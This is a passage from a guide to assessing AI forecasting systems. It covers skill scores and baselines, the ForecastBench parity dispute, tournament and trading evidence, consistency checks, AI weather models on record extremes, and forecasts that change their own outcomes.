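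Practical tests are still possible despite the impossibility theorems, which apply to tests that every honest expert passes, even one who says 50% every day because the event really is unpredictable. A flood office can instead require a system to beat the regional flood service by a stated margin, and turn away honest experts who can't. Random forecasts will do worse on average than the service if its probabilities are correct. But if the service is badly calibrated, a system can beat it just by correcting its probabilities, which is the trick *Calibeating* is named after. The assessor should therefore recalibrate the service's forecasts before the comparison.

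### Choosing a baseline

| Baseline | How to obtain it | Where it is hard to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | the share of earlier cases in which the event happened | events with few warning signs |
| Persistence | how often the present state has lasted until the forecast horizon | things that change slowly, such as the level of a large river |
| Existing expert or model | the forecast that users already receive, recorded at the same moment | wherever a good service exists |
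| Market price | the price at the moment of the forecast | public events on which many people bet |

The base rate has to come from records that predate the test. Calculating it from the test cases would rely on information that nobody had at the time.

Persistence is the assumption that conditions will stay as they are, and it can predict much better than the base rate. If the river that floods in one wet-season week out of ten has a 50% chance of flooding again after a flood week, its chance of flooding after a dry week must be about 5.6%. Forecasting these two probabilities gives a Brier score of 0.072, compared with 0.090 for always forecasting 10%. A fair persistence baseline uses probabilities, because forecasting a flood with certainty after every flood week and none after every dry week would score 0.100, which is worse than the base rate.

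The skill score expresses how much a system improves on its baseline:

skill score = 1 − (Brier score of the system ÷ Brier score of the baseline)

A perfect forecaster has a skill score of 1, or 100%. A score of zero means no improvement over the baseline, and a negative score means that the baseline is better. A skill score is uninformative unless the baseline is named. For example, if a vendor's system has a Brier score of 0.072 on this river, its skill is 20% relative to the base rate and zero relative to persistence.

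Even the right baseline leaves open whether the system adds anything to what its users already have. A system can match the flood service by copying it, or by making equally good forecasts from different evidence. Kavaler and Smorodinsky describe a test by Feinberg and Stewart, called cross-calibration, that separates the two cases. The assessor groups the cases by both forecasts at once and checks how often the event happened in each group. These figures are invented:

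| Flood service | New system | Weeks | Weeks with a flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 700 | 55 (8%) |
| 10% | 40% | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| 40% | 10% | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| 40% | 40% | 100 | 55 (55%) |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.120, so the system's skill relative to the service is zero. But in weeks when the service forecasts 10%, a flood is about three times as likely if the system forecasts 40% as it is if the system also forecasts 10%. Someone who used both forecasts and gave the frequencies in the last column would score 0.113. If the system had copied the service, the two middle rows would be empty. If it had given its forecasts at random, the flood frequency would have matched the service's forecast in both rows, at 10% in the second and 40% in the third.

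When forecasts take many different values, the assessor can fit a formula that predicts the event from the log odds of the AI system's forecast and the baseline forecast. On cases not used for the fitting, the formula should predict the event more accurately than the baseline alone.

### The ForecastBench dispute

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2015 study found that they could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI now matches them, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the questions in this benchmark come from databases of figures such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

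The Institute tested whether the leading systems differed from the superforecasters in accuracy. The p-values were 0.41 for a system from the startup Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if two forecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. Such a gap is no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't prove equality, because a test with too few questions also gives high p-values. To show parity, an evaluator would have to state beforehand how large a gap counts as negligible, then show that the true gap is smaller.

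The Institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It says the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline dates from July 2024. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute also acknowledges the baseline's age. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss and revise them.

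It also asks whether the AI systems were copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, and the Institute had earlier found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and those prices. Good Judgment cites a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did as well as the market. For one decision, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Such a system may be accurate, but a user who can look up the price gains no foreknowledge from it.

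Good Judgment cites September 2025 as evidence that humans can do better. Superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance that month, when the market probability was slightly more than 90%. The cut happened, but one success of this kind proves very little. A 100% forecast improves the Brier score by only 0.006 over a 92% forecast, and it would have received the worst possible score if the cut had not happened.

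### Correcting for 527 tests

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an unreviewed forum post by a pseudonymous author, is the most detailed analysis of the copying question. It compares each forecaster's Brier score with the market's on the benchmark's market questions. On their 57 settled questions, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003, which gives the superforecasters a skill score of 17% relative to the market. The same forecasts have a skill score of 67% relative to always saying 50%.

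Of the 527 entries with enough settled questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Only Cassi's entry (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' (p = 0.017) did significantly better by the usual standard, and neither result remained significant after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

The correction is needed because, under the usual standard, an entry exactly as good as the market has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better. Before the correction, Dominus found that 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, which left 90 that might be equal to it. Chance alone should make about two of those 90 look significantly better, and two did.

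Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to keep the expected share of false positives among accepted results to at most 5%. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value within its limit, and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value.

| Rank | Limit | Actual p-value |
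|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 × 1 ÷ 527 = 0.00009 | 0.004 (Cassi) |
| 2 | 0.05 × 2 ÷ 527 = 0.00019 | 0.017 (superforecasters) |
| 3 | 0.05 × 3 ÷ 527 = 0.00028 | 0.035 |

All other entries had p-values above even the last rank's limit of 0.05, so the procedure accepted none of them. In the other direction, it accepted 442 entries. The limit at rank 442 is 0.042, which is fairly high because so many entries had done badly. About 22 of the 442 could still be false positives.

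Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be tested without correction because other people had named them weeks earlier. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start, but much less convincing for Cassi. The Institute singled out Cassi's system because it ranked so high on the leaderboard, and Dominus then tested it largely on the results behind that ranking. A fair test of Cassi would use only questions settled after July.

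Dominus also writes that the 442 entries scored worse than the price they were shown, but the significance test used a different price. Forecasters saw each market's price from ten days before their forecasts were due, while the benchmark compared them with the price on the due date. The later price was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084), so some of the 442 may have beaten the price they saw. A simpler count in the same analysis, without a significance test, suggests that 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than they would have by copying the price they saw. By a rough calculation, Cassi would still have failed the correction if the test had used the older price.

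The clearest evidence on copying comes from models that the Institute ran twice on the same questions, once without the price and once with it. On the benchmark's index, where answering 50% every time scores 50, they scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill therefore came from the price, and their own reasoning made the forecasts slightly worse than the price alone. Outside developers don't publish their prompts, so this may not hold for the best systems.

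Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. The superforecasters' forecasts did not change between April and August, but their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the pool of questions had become harder. The superforecasters also answered only one set of questions, in 2024, while some AI systems have answered more than 3,000 later ones. Measuring each against the market is a reasonable way to allow for this difference, but giving both the same questions would be better.

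The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but news coverage up to early December included no results. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* nevertheless stated that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. It also reported that about a year earlier, the Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

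### FutureEval

FutureEval, a series of tournaments run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, is better designed for comparing humans with AI. Professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions in the same season, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus reports that in spring 2026 it chose the ten best of 173 bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, then compared those ten with the professionals on 99 other questions. Choosing the bots by their scores on those 99 would have favoured bots that had been lucky on them.

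The bot team scored −1.25 in the spring (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37). Zero means the teams are equal, and a negative score means the professionals did better. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had scored −20.03. Wilson reports −0.26 for summer 2026, with a p-value of 0.935. The large gap of 2025 has almost certainly narrowed, although the remaining difference could still favour either side. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems might surpass the professionals by mid-2027.

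These results are for teams of bots, while a hospital or ministry would probably buy a single bot. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team in the spring. Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help, since a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus warns that rankings of individuals are less reliable than the team comparison, because ranking more forecasters makes it more likely that luck puts one in the wrong place.

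### The Metaculus Cup

An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot. It finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The winner among hundreds of entrants has usually been lucky as well as good, so the result is weak evidence that Liang's bot is the best. At the time of the report, the bot was also leading a separate competition for bots, which is better evidence because it had already been singled out after the first result.

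Three AI systems finishing in the top five is stronger evidence about AI forecasters in general, but how strong depends on how many AI systems entered. If 20 of 500 equally skilled entrants were AI systems, at least three of them would finish in the top five about once in 1,900 contests. If 100 of the 500 were AI systems, this would happen in about 6% of contests.

The Cup also does not compare AI with the best humans, who may not enter. Its questions were settled within four months, and it rewarded forecasters who were close to the truth for longest. A bot that updates its forecasts day and night therefore has an advantage even if its judgement is no better. Constant updating could be valuable to a flood office, but it is a different skill from foreseeing events years ahead. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, calls recent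 tournament successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

### Trading profits

Trading is, in principle, a good test of foreknowledge, because traders can expect to profit only if they know something the price does not already reflect. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Preseen co-founder Theo Summer used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The Hindustan Times calls this the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history.

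Luck is a more plausible explanation than it seems. In a market where no bet has an advantage, no strategy gives a better than 1-in-N chance of ever multiplying a stake by N. Turning $35 into $1.94 million multiplies it by about 55,000, so if a million people each staked $35 and bet as boldly as possible, up to 18 could be expected to get that far without any skill. Millions of Americans use prediction markets, although few bet like that. Summer may well have an excellent system, but people heard about his account because it had done so well. His record was selected for its success, like the tipster's ten correct predictions, which only one recipient saw.

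FutureSearch's results are less dramatic. Its $100,000 portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% between June and September, which a few lucky bets could explain. Alexander reports that the company also claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and notes that this could be luck. He still believes such claims, because people who extrapolate trends had long predicted that AI would overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027, and he would expect large trading profits when it did. But that prediction can't show whether a particular firm's profits came from skill, and firms that lose money have less reason to report their results.

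Profit also depends on how much a trader stakes. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 agents bet on World Cup matches. It reports that 68% of them would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets according to their own probabilities. Bet sizes can therefore make a good forecaster lose money or let a poor one profit from a few large, lucky bets.

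An assessor who is offered a trading record should ask for every account and every bet from a start date fixed in advance. The record should include the market price and the system's own probability at the time of each bet, so the assessor can score both as forecasts and see which was more accurate.

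## Checking forecasts when outcomes are few or far off

Brier scores, tournaments and trading records can be used to check forecasts only once outcomes are known. A government that asks how likely a pandemic is before 2040 can't wait until then to check the forecast, and a flood office that asks about a flood higher than any on record has no past cases to test with. Assessors have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the system's forecasts contradict each other, or how well it predicts extreme events left out of its training data.

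### Betting against contradictory forecasts

Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a dam will need major repairs before 2040 and, when asked separately, a 50% chance that it won't. Nobody has to wait until 2040 to know that at least one of these forecasts is wrong. If the system treats its probabilities as fair prices for tickets that pay $1, a trader can sell it one ticket on each outcome:

| | If the dam needs repairs | If it doesn't |
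|---|---|---|
| Price of the "repairs" ticket | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |
| Price of the "no repairs" ticket | +$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| Payment on the winning ticket | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Trader's profit | $0.10 | $0.10 |

If the two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the trader would buy both tickets instead. Economists call such a certain profit arbitrage.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use arbitrage to measure how badly forecasts contradict each other. The profit on simple tickets is a poor measure because it depends only on the size of the gap. A system that gives a dam failure 1% and "no failure" 89% also misses 100% by 10 points, but its second answer implies a risk of 11%, eleven times the first. The trader therefore bets under rules based on the logarithmic score. If he moves the probability of an event from *p* to *q*, he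 gains ln *q* − ln *p* if it happens and ln(1 − *q*) − ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The measure is the largest profit he can guarantee, whatever happens. For an event with probability *a* and its negation with probability *b*, it is

guaranteed profit = −2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*))

For forecasts of 60% and 50%, the trader moves them to about 55% and 45% and earns 0.01 whatever the outcome. For 1% and 89%, the trader earns 0.057. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 0.01. They allow some tolerance because a language model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice, and a difference between 48% and 50% is no reason to reject the model.

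They apply the measure to ten rules of probability. Here are five of them, with invented forecasts that break each one:

| Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 100%. | 60% for repairs, 50% for no repairs |
| Two wordings of one question get the same answer. | 30% that the river floods the town, 45% that the town suffers a flood from the river |
| An event is no more likely than anything it implies. | 20% for a level above 6 metres, 15% for a level above 5 metres |
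| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both. | 20% for a storm, 50% for a flood if the storm comes, 25% for both (it should be 10%) |
| The chance of an event is the average of its chances with and without a condition, weighted by how likely the condition is. | 50% for a wet winter, 30% for a flood after a wet winter, 10% after a dry one, 35% overall (it should be 20%) |

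The assessor should ask each question in a separate session, because a model that can see its earlier answer can adjust the next one to match.

### How much consistency reveals about accuracy

A forecaster who knows nothing about the dam can answer 50% to every question. The answers for repairs and no repairs then add up to 100%, so the trader can't make a certain profit. Under the published rules, always answering 50% passes seven of the ten checks. It fails the storm-and-flood rule, which requires 50% of 50%, or 25%, for the pair. An equally uninformed forecaster who treats each event as a separate coin toss would answer 25% for the pair and pass that check too.

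Consistency could still be a useful sign of accuracy if better forecasters contradict themselves less in practice. To test this, Paleka and colleagues gave eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, questions whose outcomes were known. They took 242 questions from forecasting platforms and generated another 1,000 from news articles. The table gives the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score. A correlation near 1 means that less consistent forecasters were reliably less accurate, and zero means no relation.

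| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-and-flood rule | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Event and negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Weighted average over a condition | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors in a general academic exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Results on the ten checks together correlated with forecasting accuracy only slightly more strongly than scores on an academic exam unrelated to forecasting. Much of the correlation probably exists because stronger models are better at most things, as Paleka and colleagues partly acknowledge. The storm-and-flood rule is more promising because its correlation was high on both sets of questions. But it was the best of ten rules on one of those sets, and the test covered few models, all from 2024.

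OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on the platform questions. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a smaller model's answers to satisfy one consistency rule, the answers became more consistent on that rule, but their accuracy and their consistency on other rules didn't reliably improve. A developer could therefore train a system to pass published checks without making it a better forecaster, so an assessor should write new checks for each test.

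Consistency checks can justify rejecting a system but not approving it. Their advantage is that they work immediately, for forecasts at any horizon. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that will be settled by the end of 2028. Anyone will then be able to compare consistency with accuracy over a longer period.

### Why short-range skill may not carry over

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of war between two countries at 0.1% a month and another puts it at 0.3%. Their scores on questions about the next month will be almost identical, and even after five years there will probably have been no war, whoever is right. Over twenty years, at a constant monthly risk, the first figure implies a 21% chance of war and the second 51%. That difference would matter a great deal to a ministry planning for twenty years, but the forecasters' records on monthly questions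 would hardly help it tell which of them is right.

Short-term questions also reward habits that help less with long-term ones. A forecaster can do well on three-month questions by reading the latest news and assuming that little else will change. Over twenty years, that news matters less, and many of the conditions behind the base rate may change.

There is little direct evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Astral Codex Ten mentions one encouraging study of 25-year forecasts, but it covered only human forecasters. The ideal experiment would be to remove all knowledge of recent events from an AI and ask it to forecast them, but this is a backtest and has all the leakage problems described earlier.

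Forecasters with a good general record can still do badly in one field, as forecasts about AI show. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It cites a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, that year. Starting from the base rate and adjusting it slightly works well for most subjects but may work badly when progress speeds up. Some experts see no general fault, because the misses are all related and could amount to a single large error. An assessor can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

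Telling the system to assume faster progress does not seem to help. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the system then raises its estimates for all questions about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

When an outcome is far off, assessors can partly check the forecast by asking the system to predict earlier milestones. If a system gives a sea wall a 40% chance of failing by 2045, the assessor can also ask how far the wall will sink by 2027, 2028 and 2030. Large errors would show, long before 2045, that the system misunderstands how the wall is ageing, though accurate answers would not prove the 40% right.

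### Conditional and causal forecasts

Many safety decisions depend on conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if something else happens first. A flood office might ask how likely the town is to flood if the dam operator releases water on Tuesday. These forecasts are harder to check because they can't be scored if the condition isn't met, which here means the operator releases no water that day. If the condition is met in one case out of ten, only about 100 of 1,000 forecasts can be checked.

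In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that the systems did not seem to fully understand such questions. The experts expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They would not guess whether current systems beat an average intelligent person, but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. The Institute is working on a benchmark to measure this. Until its results are out, a buyer should not assume that a system that scores well on ordinary questions will also do well on conditional ones.

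A correct conditional forecast can still lead to a bad decision, because it doesn't say what causes what. In this invented record of 1,000 storms, a coastal town evacuates mostly before severe ones:

| Storms | Evacuated | Of these, with deaths | Not evacuated | Of these, with deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 180 | 54 (30%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| Mild | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 760 | 38 (5%) |
| All | 220 | 55 (25%) | 780 | 50 (6%) |

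Evacuation halves the risk of deaths in both severe and mild storms, but the town evacuates when the danger is already high. A well-calibrated system would therefore forecast a 25% chance of deaths if the town evacuates and 6% if it doesn't. A mayor who took these forecasts as advice would wrongly keep everyone at home.

The mayor needs a causal forecast, which compares the same storm with and without an evacuation. One approach is to make a separate conditional forecast for every combination of relevant circumstances, such as the strength of the storm and the time of day. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but manageable for an AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, at least one company tries something similar, but there is no known study of how well it works. The method fails if the list omits a circumstance that matters.

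Researchers can't check a causal forecast against history, because each storm happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see how the outcomes differ. They can then score ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts about the same game. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the Institute thinks the gap in scores between the three kinds of forecast may be similar in both. A flood office could run the same kind of experiment on its hydraulic model by simulating one storm with the floodgate open and then closed.

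### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasts can be checked within days, but the most dangerous weather may have no precedent in the data. Physics-based models use equations to calculate how the atmosphere moves, and those equations don't change when the temperature breaks a record. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather, so their accuracy on ordinary days doesn't show that they can forecast weather unlike any in those years.

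Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by withholding strong cyclones from training. They trained one version of the AI model FourCastNet on the full weather data from 1979 to 2015. They trained another without any tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the three strongest classes, and others without such cyclones in only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They then used every version to forecast Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

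Sun and colleagues found that the versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so the usual overall score did not reveal a problem. But a model trained without any strong cyclones could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms. The results were more promising when the training data included strong cyclones from a different region.

Tests on real record-breaking weather seemed to confirm the weakness. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF. The comparison covered thousands of record hot, cold and windy events (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). It took local records from 1979 to 2017 and tested how well three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather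 and FuXi, forecast later events that broke them (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond the record*). The AI models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that "physics-based models remain indispensable" for the most extreme events (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release, 2026).

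*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) is more favourable to AI. It compared AI systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. An ensemble is a set of forecasts that represent different ways the weather could develop, and the share of those forecasts that contain an event is used as its probability.

For about 90% of 41 storms in the 2025 season, Google DeepMind's FGN gave the observed positions a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble did. GenCast, an earlier system from the same company, did so for 78%. Both AI systems also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately. But they underestimated peak winds, mainly in the earlier part of the forecast, while ECMWF's average error stayed below 10%. The AI ensembles also had calibration errors.

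The 90% figure probably doesn't represent all storms. Chalumeau and colleagues dropped 12 of the 53 storms from 2025 because too few ensemble members contained a recognisable cyclone. They also tested only storms that occurred, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a system forecasts a cyclone that never forms.

### How the weather results fit together

Part of the disagreement arises because some forecasts give a single value and others, such as ensembles, give a range of possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's maximum temperature has a 90% chance of being 36 °C and a 10% chance of being 42 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. The single forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 36.6 °C. A model trained to minimise squared error will therefore not forecast a record, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly, and it will be 5.4 °C too low whenever 42 °C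 occurs. An ensemble that had learned the same probabilities would give a record a 10% chance.

Van Velthoven and colleagues object that Zhang and colleagues tested single-forecast AI models of this kind, and only on events that turned out to be extreme. HRES also gives a single forecast, but it is one possible course of the weather rather than an average, so it sometimes reaches 42 °C. Scoring only the days with records favours such a forecast because its false alarms on other days don't count. Someone who forecast a record every day would score very well. A fair test fixes the threshold beforehand and scores all days.

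Two studies did this for 2022 and found that AI ensembles forecast record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that two AI systems had Brier scores 24% and 21% better than ECMWF's for record heat three days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI systems. A simple statistical correction lowered ECMWF's figure to between 9% and 16%, but its Brier score was still worse than those of the AI systems. A weather service should therefore correct its existing ensemble before comparing it with a new one.

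In the tests by Van Velthoven and colleagues, four AI ensembles also did better on cold records, but the results for wind were mixed. One small AI model was 29% worse than ECMWF two days ahead. For one of the best systems, about 99% of the improvement on heat came from days without a record. It raised fewer false alarms but was hardly better at forecasting the records themselves. Evidence on the most extreme heat is also limited, because only 28 cases exceeded the old record by more than twice the normal year-to-year variation, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

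Even whether an event counts as a record depends on the dataset. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions of the weather, both partly based on models. One contained about 623,000 record-breaking cases for 2022 and the other about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI systems clearly scored better than ECMWF against one dataset, but ECMWF did better on some measures against the other. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations favored the AI systems, although about half of the stations' records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles. For safety-critical uses, the assessor should score forecasts against readings from instruments at the places that matter, such as the river gauge.

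The cyclone results differ because a storm's path and its strength are separate problems. According to Zhang's own conference slides, AI models forecast cyclone tracks better than HRES but intensity worse, which matches the newer findings. Even for tracks, averages can hide rare failures. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather was better overall but worse on storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

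A local record is also not necessarily new to the model. The heatwave of July 2022 broke London's record, but the training data of a global model included hotter days elsewhere. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones everywhere from the training data, a much harder test that none of the newer comparisons repeated, but they used an older model that gives single forecasts. It is still unknown whether today's ensembles could forecast an event with no precedent anywhere, and Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out such a limit. The evidence supports using AI ensembles for record heat, at least alongside a physics-based ensemble, but not relying on them alone for a cyclone's peak winds.

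### Testing a system outside its experience

A flood office can adapt the cyclone experiment to its own river if the developer is willing to retrain the model:

1. Reserve recent years that include several large floods for testing.
2. Train one version on the earlier years without their largest floods, leaving out the days before and after each flood as well.
3. Train a second version on the same years without an equal number of ordinary days.
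4. Have both versions forecast every day of the reserved years, and compare their scores on the large floods, their false alarms and their overall accuracy.

If the first version does much worse on the large floods, the model needs similar events in its training data to forecast them well, and the office should not rely on it above the highest level in that data. If both versions do equally well, that is some evidence that the model can extrapolate, but only about as far beyond its training data as the test went. This test is rarely an option for a language-model forecaster, because retraining a large language model this way would usually cost too much.

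Another approach is to check whether forecasts are physically plausible, but the choice of test matters. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. They also trained a model that could "predict" the previous 6.5 days of weather from today's, which should be practically impossible because small errors grow rapidly when physical equations run backwards. Yet the more physically realistic models were less accurate. Pangu-Weather's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days when it moved forward in 24-hour steps. One-hour steps brought its behaviour closer to the butterfly effect but reduced this to 2.0 days.

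The result of a physical test doesn't prove whether a model's forecasts are good or bad. For example, Chalumeau and colleagues found that low pressure and strong wind went together in the AI forecasts almost as closely as in the reference data, even though the forecast winds were too weak. The most useful tests can reveal errors that would change a decision. A flood office could increase the rain in a past storm by 20% and check that the forecast level rises, that it doesn't stop just below the historical maximum, and that water doesn't disappear between two gauges.

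Researchers can also construct plausible extremes that have never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The simulated storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. An assessor could compare an AI system's forecast of such a case with a physics-based model's. Because no real outcome exists, the assessor could use a disagreement to decide where to investigate, but not to judge which model is right.

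In daily use, the office should run a physics-based model alongside the AI system and decide beforehand what to do when they disagree. For example, a hydrologist could review both forecasts if either predicts a level above the flood wall. Averaging the two would be riskier, because the average can fall below the top of the wall even when one model correctly forecasts a flood. The physics-based model can also be wrong, as ECMWF's was when it missed heat records.

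Weather services are also combining AI and physics-based models. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of forecasts from 11 institutions, backed by the World Meteorological Organization. It includes hybrids in which an AI model steers the large-scale weather in a physics-based model, which then adds the local detail and extremes.

A similar combination can estimate the probability of very rare events. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, ran 400 simulations of a physics-based climate model. At regular intervals, an AI model forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave. The method then copied those simulations, dropped others, and corrected the probabilities for this selection. It gave accurate estimates for heatwaves expected once in up to 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary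 simulations were reliable only up to about 50 years. The AI model alone gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves expected every few decades. The method's estimates apply to the simulated climate, and their accuracy for the real climate is limited by the accuracy of the climate model.

Finally, a system can abstain when a case lies outside its tested range. The flood office might set limits for rainfall, snow cover and river level, and require the system to report "outside tested range" whenever an input exceeds its limit. The limits should apply to the inputs rather than to the forecast, because a model that underestimates extremes may forecast ordinary conditions in these cases. They should also cover combinations of inputs, since a system may have been tested on heavy rain and on frozen ground but not on both together.

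An abstention must trigger a warning and a fallback, such as running the physics-based model and calling the duty hydrologist, because unfamiliar conditions are often the dangerous ones. Abstentions must also count in the test, since a system that abstains from every difficult case will score very well on the rest. The assessor should score the fallback forecast whenever the system abstains and report how often that happens, separately for ordinary days and for floods.

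## When the forecast changes the outcome

A flood forecast doesn't change how high the river rises, but it does affect how many people drown, because a town that expects a flood can evacuate. A forecast of deaths is therefore performative, meaning that releasing it changes the probability of the event it describes.

A performative forecast can be self-defeating or self-fulfilling. If the flood office gives a 40% chance of deaths in a riverside district and the district evacuates, probably nobody will die. The forecast was self-defeating, which is the purpose of a warning, but anyone who only compares forecasts with outcomes will count it as a false alarm. King and Mertens describe a self-fulfilling forecast in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* as "a prediction that somehow brings about its own truth". The surgeon Ewen Harrison gives an example in Science Media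 Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*. A hospital reserves intensive rehabilitation after knee replacements for patients who an AI tool predicts will recover well. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover slowly, which makes the tool seem accurate.

An assessor can sometimes avoid the problem by checking forecasts of a different event. A flood forecast hardly affects the level at a river gauge, unless the operator of an upstream dam acts on it. The flood office can therefore check its level forecasts in the usual way and study evacuations separately. Hospitals rarely have this option, because doctors treat the same patients whose outcomes the model forecasts.

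### The retraining trap

Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 40% risk of a complication. The hospital treats everyone with a risk of 30% or more, and the treatment halves the risk, so only 20% of the group have the complication. An auditor compares 40% with 20% and reports that the model overstates the risk by a factor of two. The developer retrains the model on the new data, which lowers the group's score to 20%. That is below the threshold, so the hospital stops treating these patients and their risk returns to 40%.

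| Year | Forecast | Treatment | Patients with the complication | What a naive audit finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | yes | 20% | forecast twice as high as it should be |
| 2 | 20% | no | 40% | forecast half as high as it should be |
| 3 | 40% | yes | 20% | forecast twice as high as it should be |

The original forecast was correct for patients who don't get the treatment. The auditor tested it on patients who did.

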